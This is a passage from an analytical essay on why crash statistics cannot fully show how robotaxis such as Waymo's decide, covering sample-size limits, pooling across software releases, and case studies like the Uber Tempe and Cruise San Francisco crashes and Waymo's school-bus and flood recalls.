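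A report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans has the same problem. It puts Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes objects that one crash makes up a third of the statistical case. If that means there were three crashes in all, the ratio could plausibly be anything from 0.3 to 4.4, even if the ride-hail rate is exact.

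If we counted only crashes that the Waymo vehicle started, the number would be zero, as far as anyone knows. The upper limit would then be 1.1 per 100 million miles, but the human figure would have to be lowered too, because human drivers also die in crashes that others start.

### Driving to safety

Engineers knew about this difficulty long before robotaxis existed. In the early 1990s Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing could not demonstrate the reliability required of critical aerospace software. A common target for an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one machine.

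*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applied similar reasoning to cars. Its abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprints in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, puts the mileage needed at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions. The range is wide because the mileage depends on the question. Showing that a fleet with no deaths has a lower death rate than the 2024 national rate takes about 250 million miles. If a fleet's true death rate is 20 per cent below the national rate, it takes about 6 billion miles to have an even chance of showing the difference. If it is 10 per cent below, it takes about 23 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting vehicles on sale, because the fleets of the time would have needed decades or centuries to cover the distance.

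Their paper is still in dispute. Phil Koopman called its calculations dated, arguing that researchers have since found further limits on what such calculations establish. Peter Ladkin replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Ladkin, 2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. He regrets that the paper cites neither of the aerospace papers, but defends its calculations and says that neither the questions nor the answers have aged.

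Autonomous fleets now drive far more miles, though the arithmetic is the same. Google's test cars had covered 435,000 miles by April 2013, with drivers ready to intervene. When Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman calculated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need about 20 years without a death to reach 300 million miles. Waymo's fleet now covers that distance in about 18 months.

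That record has settled the question for injuries, at least compared with the average driver. For deaths, Zipper reports Koopman's estimate that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles. This seems about right if Waymo's vehicles are much safer than average. A fleet with half the national death rate would have about a 60 per cent chance of showing an improvement after 1 billion miles and 85 per cent after 2 billion. At the pace of early 2026, Waymo will reach 2 billion miles in about 2035, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

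Kalra and Paddock's warning about proving safety before release still holds, because Waymo collected most of this evidence while already carrying the public. A new company cannot use those miles as evidence that its own vehicles are safe, and it is not obvious that Waymo can use them for a new version of its software.

Researchers can study deaths indirectly in the meantime. Scanlon (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and simulated Waymo's software in place of the human drivers. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids the deadly mistakes people make, but it can't reveal deadly mistakes that only the software would make, because the sample consists entirely of crashes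 by human drivers.

Waymo also points out that its vehicles do not speed, that they have no human driver who could be drunk or distracted, and that it requires passengers to wear seat belts. Henry Liu, the Michigan engineer who questioned Waymo's data, suspects that robotaxi passengers will often leave their belts off. If so, a crash that would only bruise a belted driver could kill an unbelted passenger, and deaths would fall by less than crashes.

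### One record, many systems

The Poisson calculation assumes a constant rate. Waymo's 271.3 million miles, however, come from a series of software releases and several generations of hardware, in a growing number of places. The pooled crash rate is an average of their separate rates, weighted by mileage:

pooled rate = (n₁λ₁ + n₂λ₂ + … ) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … )

Here n₁ is the mileage of the first release and λ₁ is its crash rate, and so on for later releases. A recent change has little effect on this average. If the injury rate had doubled over the latest 20 million miles, about five weeks of driving, Waymo's overall reduction would have fallen only from 82 to 81 per cent.

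Liu doubts that it is fair to compare a record running "from version 1.0 to 3.0" with human driving. Koopman told Zipper that a bad update could turn the vehicles into a "death machine" by next Tuesday, and that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman extends the point to new equipment and new operating areas, either of which can make past data less predictive.

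A crash in October 2025 illustrates the risk from new areas. Waymo was testing freeway driving but had not yet enabled it on all its vehicles. A routing error sent a vehicle without it onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Over the next two minutes, four vehicles got around it. A fifth driver hit a pickup truck while trying to pass, and the truck went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Its two passengers complained of back pain. No one could have predicted this crash from millions of miles of driving on city streets. Waymo's published comparison would also exclude it, even if someone had died, because it happened on a freeway and nothing touched the Waymo vehicle.

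Waymo gives three reasons for pooling data across software releases. Recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown so fast, smaller samples give less certain results, and safety researchers routinely pool data even across manufacturers, for instance when they study automatic emergency braking. These are good reasons to use pooled data to measure how Waymo has affected road safety so far. Waymo itself says that the safety of a new release is a separate question, which it answers with tests before release and a safety case.

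Koopman's proposal would cause little delay in comparing injury rates with the human benchmark. If the whole fleet switched to a new release with the same injury rate as the old one, a week of driving would be enough to show that the release beat that benchmark. Showing that it was no worse than its predecessor would take much longer. Ruling out a 50 per cent increase in injury crashes would take about 25 million miles, or six weeks. Ruling out a 20 per cent increase would take about 125 million miles, or seven months, and the software would probably have changed again by then. For deaths, each reset would require at least another 250 million miles.

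### Carrying a record over to new software

The alternative is to give a new release some credit for its predecessors' miles. Developers can support this with regression tests, which check that the new version still does well in situations that earlier versions handled. According to Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, every major update goes through real-world testing and simulation. Regression tests are good at catching old faults that return but weaker at catching new ones, since nobody has written tests for situations that nobody thought of. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add that nobody can look inside modern driving software to see how it will fail, and that it may fail in routine driving as well as in rare situations.

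A developer can also try to show that a change is small by measuring how often the old and new versions would behave differently. The size of the code edit is a poor measure, because in the example of the parked van, doubling a single weight sent the vehicle across the centre line. If the two versions differ on one mile in every thousand, the new behaviour would have to cause one death per 100,000 affected miles to add one death per 100 million miles overall. However, deadly situations also take up a tiny share of all miles, so a change that affected only how the vehicle responds to children stepping into the road would count as very small on this measure.

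Bayesian statistics makes the credit explicit. An analyst starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each crash rate is before the new data arrive, and then updates it with those data. With a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible, a death-free record gives the same limit derived above, 3 ÷ n. This supports Ladkin's remark that a Bayesian version of Kalra and Paddock's calculation would give much the same result. A prior built from earlier releases gives a lower limit, but how much lower depends on how much the analyst trusts the miles driven on those releases.

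Suppose cars have driven 250 million miles with old software and 20 million with new software, all without a death. If the old miles don't count, the upper limit on the new software's death rate is 15 per 100 million miles. If each old mile counts as half a new one, the limit is 2.1, and with full credit it is 1.1. The limit depends far more on how much the old miles are discounted than on the 20 million new miles. Crash data cannot determine that discount, because it depends on how similar the two versions are.

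### What stable results say about the developer

The best argument for applying a good safety record to new software is that the record reflects the company as well as its software. If a developer has changed its system repeatedly without its crash rate getting worse, that is evidence that it catches bad changes before release.

Waymo's injury crash rate has been stable. It was 0.6 per million miles over the first 7.1 million rider-only miles, according to a 2024 paper that Skeptic summarises, and 0.67 over all 271.3 million. The fleet drove about 100 million miles in the most recent six months, calculated by subtracting the totals Waymo published for the end of 2025 from those for June 2026.

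| Outcome | Waymo's crashes, to December 2025 | Waymo's crashes, January to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers, January to June 2026 | Reduction, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 119 | 64 | 361 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 47 | 33 | 160 | 79% |
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 0 | 20 | 100% |

These numbers are approximate because Waymo rounds its percentages and because the later totals add Atlanta, including any miles driven there before 2026. Still, they address the concern that a cumulative figure might hide a recent decline. Waymo emphasises that its results held up while it expanded into Atlanta and began serving airports.

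The rule of three also limits this argument. If a developer has put out 30 releases and none was seriously worse than the one before, up to about 10 per cent of its releases could still be bad. After 100 such releases, the limit falls to 3 per cent. The calculation assumes that each release ran long enough to expose a serious fault and that the developer's methods have not changed. Outsiders can't make this calculation for Waymo because it publishes mileage by location but not by release.

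A bad release would also give the whole fleet the same fault at once, whereas human drivers don't all get worse on the same day. Skeptic counts fleet-wide updates as an advantage of driverless cars because one update can correct thousands of vehicles.

Waymo's attempt to stop its vehicles from passing stopped school buses is a direct test of its process. Waymo recalled the software in December 2025 and said it had fully deployed a fix by 17 November. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query on 6 November 2026 into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so the incidents were not counted in the crash rate. The stable results are good evidence that Waymo catches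 changes that would injure many more people, but no evidence that it catches a fault like this one.

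## Can two vehicles with the same crash rate decide differently?

Vehicles that decide in quite different ways can have the same crash rate, so the rate cannot show which way of deciding produced it. If a fleet drove enough miles on one software release, that would reduce doubts about small numbers and changing software, but even an exact crash rate would not remove this limit. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence fits several accounts equally well.

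The argument has three premises:

1. A crash rate adds up the results of many kinds of situation.
2. Different driving policies can give the same total.
3. Different decision structures can give the same driving policy.

If all three premises are true, a crash rate does not determine what a vehicle would do in a given situation, let alone why. The first premise is arithmetic, but the other two need examples.

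### A sum over situations

Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, write the crash rate as a sum:

crash rate = Σ P(x) × P(crash | x)

Here x is a situation, P(x) is how often it occurs, and P(crash | x) is the chance that the vehicle crashes in that situation. Their example is a cut-in, in which another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. They describe each cut-in by the gap between the vehicles and the difference in speed.

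The driving policy determines the second factor. It also influences the first somewhat, since a vehicle that never turns across oncoming traffic avoids the hazards of doing so. But the first factor depends mostly on the roads and on other people. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested the same rule-based planner among simulated drivers with different styles. The planner's at-fault collision rate was 6.9 per cent in aggressive traffic and 11.1 per cent in cautious traffic.

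A crash rate combines all situations, so a high rate in one can offset a low rate in another. For example, two planners could each have 80 injury crashes in 100 million miles. Planner A drives slowly past parked vans and gives cyclists plenty of room, but it follows other cars closely and turns through narrow gaps in oncoming traffic. Planner B keeps well clear of other cars but drives fast past parked vans and passes close to cyclists.

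| Situation | Times met in 100 million miles | A: crashes per million times | A: crashes | B: crashes per million times | B: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked van hides a crosswalk | 2 million | 2 | 4 | 18 | 36 |
| Cyclist ahead in the lane | 4 million | 1 | 4 | 7 | 28 |
| Car ahead slows suddenly | 10 million | 4 | 40 | 1 | 10 |
| Turn across oncoming traffic | 8 million | 4 | 32 | 0.75 | 6 |
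| Total | | | 80 | | 80 |

Suppose the crashes in the first two rows injure pedestrians and cyclists, and the others injure people in cars. Then 8 of planner A's 80 crashes injure pedestrians or cyclists, compared with 64 of planner B's 80. Infinitely many other combinations of the four crash chances also give a total of 80.

The planners' equal crash rates also depend on the roads. In a district where hidden crosswalks and cyclists are twice as common, planner A would have 88 injury crashes over the same distance and planner B would have 144.

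A vehicle can even have a low crash rate, and so pass a safety test, because it drives too cautiously to do its job. Feng and colleagues describe one that keeps so far from other traffic that it cannot change lanes in time to leave the highway.

### The aggregation gap

A total does not show how the harm divides among people or circumstances. Several writers have illustrated this aggregation gap with thought experiments. Evans (2018), in *Self-driving cars can't be perfectly safe*, starts from about 32,000 road deaths a year in the United States, including 5,000 to 6,000 pedestrians. Evans imagines driverless cars that cut the total to 16,000 but double pedestrian deaths to 12,000. Deaths among everyone else would have to fall from about 26,000 to 4,000, or by 85 per cent.

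Goodall's *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (2021) makes the same point with a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians, for a net saving of 900 lives. Koopman imagines robotaxi riders facing no risk of death while the risk to pedestrians triples. By Evans's figures, total deaths would still fall from 32,000 to 18,000 if everyone except the pedestrians rode in robotaxis.

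In other versions, the remaining deaths all fall on one group. Koopman supposes that annual deaths drop from 40,000 to 10,000, but that every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding vehicle that ran a red light. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine that deaths fall by half, but that every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also describe a case where pedestrian deaths fall by 90 per cent, but vehicles rolling through stop signs cause all the rest. Sorting the deaths by type of victim would make this last case look like a complete success, because the fault appears only when they are sorted by what the vehicle did.

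Koopman's argument requires only that the school-zone outcome be possible, and he does not expect it to happen. A milder version already occurs with ordinary buses. Goodall's American figures for 2008 to 2017 show 0.015 deaths per 100 million person-miles among bus passengers, compared with 0.28 among people in cars. But buses were involved in 1.6 deaths of people outside them per 100 million vehicle miles, twice the figure for cars. This is partly because buses travel slowly through crowded streets. Per hour of driving, buses and cars have similar death rates for people outside.

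Developers can move risk between people by changing a single term in a cost function. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, ran one planner through 683 simulated scenarios with three versions of its risk term. The egoistic version counted the expected severity of collisions for the vehicle, the altruistic version counted it for other road users, and the collective version averaged the two. At one T-junction, the egoistic version turned left before another vehicle arrived, while the other two stopped to let it pass. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version raised the vehicle's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent.

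A difference of this kind may hardly show in crashes. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) compares a "selfish" planner, which minimised only its own vehicle's risk, with an "ethical" one, whose cost function included the total risk to everyone, the inequality between people's risks and the worst harm anyone might suffer. Over 2,000 simulated scenarios, the highest risks to the vehicle were similar under both planners, but the highest risks to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower under the ethical one. In the simulated crashes, however, pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar harm under both. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in their risk model and to the small number of crashes. If the small number of crashes is the main reason, a crash count would have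 missed a real difference between the planners.

### How far finer statistics go

Breaking the figures down by type of road user quickly separates planners A and B. Over 10 million miles, planner A would injure a pedestrian or cyclist in 0.8 crashes on average, and planner B in 6.4. If an analyst attributed records with three or more such crashes to planner B and all others to planner A, the error rate would be about 5 per cent whichever planner produced the record. Waymo's fleet covers 10 million miles in less than three weeks. Waymo also publishes separate figures for pedestrians and cyclists, which show reductions large enough to rule out, for injuries, the outcome that Evans imagined.

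The same approach works for severity. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) measures how much a collision changes the vehicle's velocity. This distinguishes a planner whose collisions are parking-lot taps from one whose collisions are high-energy, even if both collide equally often.

Fine-grained statistics therefore narrow the aggregation gap a great deal, but they soon leave too few crashes in each category. Goodall notes that analysts can divide crash rates by collision angle, severity, speed and other details in a police report. Five kinds of victim, four levels of severity, eleven crash types and a split between day and night would make 440 categories. Planner A's 80 crashes would leave at least 360 of those categories empty. By the rule of three, an empty category is compatible with an average of up to three crashes over the same distance.

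Crash records may also omit some categories. Koopman and Widen list groups onto whom risk might shift, including road workers, people with sensory impairments and people with restricted mobility. Nobody can check for this shift unless crash reports identify the group's members and a benchmark for human drivers exists for the same group.

### What a crash type reveals about conduct

Crash statistics also contain information about how a vehicle drives. One that often runs into the car ahead probably follows too closely or brakes too late. Waymo's vehicles run into the car ahead far less often than human drivers do. That is good evidence about their driving, but it does not show whether they keep long gaps or react quickly.

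A vehicle can crash less often than another while following other cars more closely, so overall crash rates can't reliably show which one keeps larger gaps. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, built a simulated highway from recordings of human drivers in Michigan and ran two model vehicles on it. The first used standard formulas for following other cars and changing lanes. It crashed once every 513,000 miles, close to the paper's figure of once every 479,000 miles for human drivers. The second, trained by reinforcement learning to be both efficient and safe, crashed once every 1.54 million miles, yet it kept smaller gaps than the first.

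Sorting the crashes by type helps only partly. Feng and colleagues use five types, based on which vehicle hit the other and which was changing lanes. They point out that an autonomous vehicle may rear-end another because the other driver cut in recklessly. The same type of crash can therefore result from following too closely or from another driver's bad lane change.

Crashes in which another driver hits the autonomous vehicle from behind are also ambiguous. *AETHER* (2026) tested four learned planners in simulation and examined 200 collisions with other vehicles in which the planner was not at fault. Of these, 98 per cent were rear-end collisions. Sudden braking by the planners probably did not cause most of them, because the tested vehicle had braked harder than 4 metres per second squared in the previous two seconds in only 6 per cent of cases. The other vehicles were replaying recorded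 movements and could not react to the tested vehicle. When the simulated traffic could react, such collisions became less common for all four planners.

An investigator can measure a vehicle's following distance during ordinary driving, but that measurement is a record of conduct, not a crash statistic. Crash types recover some of the detail that an overall crash rate leaves out by giving clues about conduct, but only in situations the fleet has met.

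### Situations the fleet has not met

Suppose two planners have identical records in every category anyone has thought to use. Planner C slows beside anything large enough to hide a person. Planner D slows beside parked vehicles, because the drivers it learned from did so. Every hidden pedestrian so far has stepped out from behind a vehicle, so the two have behaved alike. If a trader then puts up a canvas market stall next to a crosswalk, planner C will slow down beside it but planner D won't.

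This is the unobserved-situations gap. Finer categories can't close it, because there is no crash yet to categorise. If a stall like this happened on average once every 500 million miles, a fleet could drive Waymo's entire 271.3 million miles and still have a 58 per cent chance of never encountering one.

The same rarity limits how much harm the difference can do. Even if planner D crashed at every such stall, it would add only 0.2 crashes per 100 million miles to a total of 80. There may be thousands of other kinds of rare situation, but a fleet also meets those roughly in proportion to how common they are. A low crash rate over a long distance is therefore good evidence that rare situations do not add up to a great deal of harm on the roads where the fleet has driven, though it doesn't show what the vehicle will do in any particular one.

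Tests of real driving software suggest that good outcomes can come from the wrong kind of behaviour. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used several hundred recorded street scenes with a pedestrian near the vehicle's path, and compared the paths that six published driving models planned with the pedestrian in view and with the pedestrian edited out. A response counted as avoidance if the pedestrian's presence moved the planned path by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance. In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian in view would have passed within a metre of where that person went. The models responded with avoidance in only 15 of those cases (1.9 per cent).

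One of the models, DiffusionDrive, seldom hit anyone, mainly because it planned to travel only half as far as the human driver had. At 8 metres per second, its planned path hit the pedestrian in 7.6 per cent of cases when the person was visible and 9.2 per cent when the person had been edited out. Yang and colleagues point out that a model with short plans can score as well as one that detects the pedestrian and yields, until the scene changes. In their data, overall scores were a poor guide to performance near pedestrians. The model that ranked first of the six over 783 scenes in Singapore ranked fifth on the 246 scenes with a pedestrian nearby.

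These were research models, and each planned from a single recorded moment and could not correct its plan a second later. Their low rate of avoidance therefore can't be used to estimate how a commercial robotaxi would behave. But the experiment shows that models with similar scores can respond differently to a person in the road, and that investigators can find the difference by changing one thing in the scene.

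### Identical conduct, different reasons

The inner-workings gap consists of differences that investigators could not detect even if they watched a vehicle in every possible situation. Suppose that two developers both penalise a collision with a pedestrian ten times as heavily as a collision with a car. One does so because pedestrians are easily hurt, the other because its lawyers expect pedestrians' claims to cost ten times as much. These choices are part of the decision structure and were made for different reasons, but the vehicles behave identically on every street.

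Two vehicles that always take the same path can also run different software. One planner might score and compare every path each time, while another looks up the answer in an enormous table that engineers copied from the first. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used a similar imaginary machine, which held a conversation by looking up stored replies. He argued that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour, as well as on the behaviour itself.

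One reply is that a decision is just a disposition to act. On this view, giving weight to a pedestrian's safety just means slowing, swerving or waiting in the right circumstances. Gilbert Ryle defended a similar account of human minds in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). If this is correct, a full set of conditional data, recording what the vehicle does in each situation, would describe its decisions completely. The calculating planner and the table would be two ways of making the same decisions. Functionalists would disagree, because they define a mental state partly by its links to other inner states, and the table has hardly any.

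The dispositional reply is convincing if the only question is who will get hurt by a fixed version of the software, because two vehicles that act alike everywhere put the same people at the same risk. On this view, any difference in their inner workings is unimportant. But a crash rate still can't show that two vehicles decide alike. That would require data on their conduct, including all the times a vehicle passed a van and nothing happened, and the data would have to cover situations the fleet has never met.

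No fleet could encounter every possible driving situation. If 20 features were enough to describe a situation, and each had only five possible values, there would be about 95 trillion combinations. At an average of 15 miles per hour, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have taken about 65 billion seconds. Even if the fleet had encountered a new combination every second, it would have covered less than 0.1% of them.

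The reply may not need every combination, because a vehicle will often behave similarly in similar situations. However, learned planners may not treat situations as similar when people would. Yang and colleagues also altered their scenes to look like night, which should not change the correct path. For all six models, this moved the planned path further on average than removing the pedestrian did. DiffusionDrive's planned speed was 37 per cent higher in the darkened scenes.

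Knowing how a planner works internally is therefore useful even to someone who thinks only conduct matters. An engineer who finds that planner D reacts to parked vehicles, not to hiding places in general, can predict what it will do at a market stall before it encounters one. Knowing why a developer chose a weight can also help predict the next release. If a change in the law made pedestrians' claims cheaper, only the developer who had relied on the lawyers' estimate would have a reason to lower the penalty.

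## Which parts of a decision does a crash count leave out?

To predict what a vehicle will do at the market stall, an engineer needs to know how its software will classify the stall, where it predicts people will appear, which movements it evaluates and how it ranks them. Each of these is a layer of the decision structure.

Other writers have asked for this sort of knowledge in more general terms. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, accepts that a robotaxi may be safer than a person on an average road, and asks what it will do when conditions become unruly. Tian and colleagues list five factors for judging decision-making software: safety, efficiency, speed of training, unselfishness and interpretability. They note that researchers measure safety mainly by how often vehicles collide. These factors are qualities of a decision rather than its parts. No published account seems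 to examine each layer of a decision for what crash statistics miss. The order below is therefore a synthesis, which follows the software from the sensors to the chosen path, then turns to rules and to what developers fix before a trip begins.

### What the vehicle takes to be there

Perception software is seldom certain what an object is. It gives each possible class a probability, and a decision rule turns the probabilities into one answer. The usual rule picks the most probable class. *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* (2019) treats this as one member of a family of rules. Each rule in the family sets a cost c(a, k) for answering a when the truth is k, and picks the answer with the lowest expected cost:

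expected cost of answer a = Σ c(a, k) × P(k)

Software that picks the most probable class in effect treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose it gives a shape beyond a van's bumper a 10 per cent chance of being a person and a 90 per cent chance of being a bin. If both mistakes carry a penalty of 1, the expected penalty is 0.1 for reporting a bin and 0.9 for reporting a person, so the software reports a bin. If mistaking a person for a bin carries a penalty of 20, the figures become 2 and 0.9, and it reports a person. Changing the penalties from equal to 20 to 1 lowers the probability above which the software reports a person from 50 per cent to 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 per cent. The drawback of the lower threshold is that the vehicle will brake for a lot of bins.

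According to the paper, unequal costs seem reasonable, but it is much less clear what they should be. Some sets of costs favour the people in the car and others the public around it. Developers also influence what the software can recognise when they choose its classes and training data.

*What should AI see?* (2022) used a public survey to weight how serious different mistakes are for a neural network that labels every pixel of a street scene. With these weights, a standard accuracy score, which measures how well the labelled areas overlap the true ones, was 8.4 percentage points lower than with the usual rule. Tuning the network for the best score would therefore have moved it away from the respondents' priorities. But the weights chosen by different groups of respondents led to almost the same labels in that network, particularly for roads and people.

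*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that weights missed objects by their speed, direction, distance and size, and by the damage a collision could do, but someone still has to decide how much each factor matters.

The best-known failure at this layer happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026) uses it as a case study of the first pedestrian death from a self-driving car. The software was driving, but the car had a human operator on board, so it was not an autonomous vehicle in the strict sense.

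The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from roughly 110 metres away. The software alternately labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path, so it did not recognise in time that she was crossing. It could not label anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. It calculated that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency action to avoid reacting to false alarms. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

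The investigation revealed a gap in the software's list of object classes that could have mattered wherever people cross away from a crosswalk. Little in Uber's earlier crash record pointed to this gap. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

### What it expects others to do

Software can also identify a person correctly but wrongly predict where that person will go. In October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco was crossing illegally in a crosswalk as a Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven car approached in adjacent lanes. Koopman describes what followed in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*.

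The robotaxi accelerated towards the pedestrian because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The human driver made the same mistake and hit her first. The robotaxi's sensors detected that collision, but the software did not account for where it might throw her. The vehicle braked only when she landed in its own lane, and hit her at nearly full speed. It stopped briefly, then drove on with her underneath, a distance of 20 feet according to Union Press. According to Cruise's recall filing the following month, the software had wrongly classed the impact as a collision from the side and was trying to pull over out of traffic.

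Koopman compares each step with what a person would have done. An inattentive driver might also have missed the significance of the crash in the next lane, and even an alert one could not have reacted fast enough to stop before the impact. But any reasonable driver would have remembered running over someone a few seconds earlier and kept the car stopped.

In a crash count, all this appears as one serious-injury crash that another driver started. The entry would probably have been the same if the robotaxi had stayed where it first stopped, because the woman had already been under a moving car. The crash also did not disprove Cruise's claim that its crash rate was far lower than that of human ride-hail drivers. The investigations found several faults that engineers would have to correct separately: a bad prediction about a person walking, no prediction about a person thrown by a collision,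 and a wrong account of what the vehicle itself had hit.

### Which movements it considers

A planner can choose only among the movements it generates. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, generates fifteen, and none takes the car more than a metre from the centre of its lane, however dangerous the lane becomes. If the car hits something, the crash record does not show whether the planner failed to generate a safer movement or generated one and scored it too low.

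On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove in. The water swept it away, but The Washington Times (2026) reports that nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the defect is that on faster roads its vehicles "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane that may be impassable.

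The recall report therefore rules out the explanation that the sensors missed the water, but at least two others remain. The planner may not have generated a full stop as a possible response to water on a fast road. Or it may have generated one but ranked it below driving on slowly, perhaps because a stationary vehicle on a fast road is likely to be hit from behind. Fixing the first fault would require adding a full stop to the options the planner generates, while fixing the second would require changing how it scores them.

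Waymo's published crash rate does not capture the San Antonio incident, in which a flood carried off an empty car. The rate does not cover that city, and the loss of an empty car adds nothing to a count of injuries. The defect extended beyond that car, however. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reports that the recall covered both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system.

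### How it weighs harm, delay and comfort

The weights in a cost function affect every trip, and most trips end without a crash. A World Economic Forum article (2018) argues that imagined crash dilemmas don't help with mundane situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with poor visibility when it is unclear whether a pedestrian wants to cross. The vehicle has to trade risk against delay at that crosswalk, whether or not anyone steps out.

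With its original weights, the planner in the example of the parked van would accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of a collision to save one second. An observer could partly infer this trade-off by watching the planner drive. Slowing to a crawl took 4 seconds longer than keeping speed and cut the chance of a collision by 0.0018. If we ignore comfort, a planner that chooses to crawl must treat a collision as at least as bad as 4 ÷ 0.0018, or about 2,200, seconds of delay. Each choice of this kind narrows the range, and none requires a crash. But the observer also needs to know the planner's own estimates of risk, because a planner that greatly overestimates the danger will crawl past the van even if it gives safety a low weight.

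Two fleets with equal crash rates could make quite different trade-offs between risk, smoothness, efficiency and interaction. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures such trade-offs from recorded driving. It calculates a continuous risk score from the distance, angle and relative speed between the vehicle and each nearby road user, and measures smoothness by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Together with measures of efficiency and interaction, these scores define a surface on which a vehicle can do better on one goal only by doing worse on another. The paper also fits a statistical model of extreme values to the riskiest moments, so it can study rare dangers without waiting for collisions.

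Crash counts are an especially poor measure of the problems caused by too much caution. In December 2025, many Waymo vehicles blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut, and the company had to suspend its service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. A stationary car rarely injures anyone, so crash statistics leave out most of the delay it causes other people.

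### Which rules bind it

A planner can treat a traffic rule as a penalty to weigh against others, like the one for crossing the centre line in the van example, or as a limit that it must not break even if doing so would reduce other penalties.

Some rules apply to the software itself. According to Koopman and Widen, a German government ethics commission's 2017 report would forbid any logic for choosing which particular people to harm in an unavoidable crash. A vehicle could contain such logic and drive for decades without using it, so its crash rate can't show whether it complies with such a rule.

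The most fully documented failure to follow a traffic rule involves school buses. American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and stay stopped until it finishes loading. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of the failure. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) covers a later incident.

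| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of a Waymo release with a new way of predicting what other road users intend |
| 22 September 2025 | First known case: a vehicle slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an evaluation after an incident in Atlanta |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs a fix on all affected vehicles |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
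| 12 January 2026 | A vehicle in Austin passes a bus after wrong advice from a remote agent |
| 23 January 2026 | The NTSB opens an investigation |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked, covering 2,895 vehicles |

Waymo's software was instructed to stay stopped for a school bus with its signals on and to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. These instructions could conflict, but both were in place before August without causing this behaviour. After the change in prediction, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting Waymo vehicle was in the bus's way, and the vehicle drove on to clear the path. The fix prevents the second instruction from overriding the first. The change in prediction had exposed a bad ordering of priorities elsewhere in the software, which no crash statistics from before August could have revealed.

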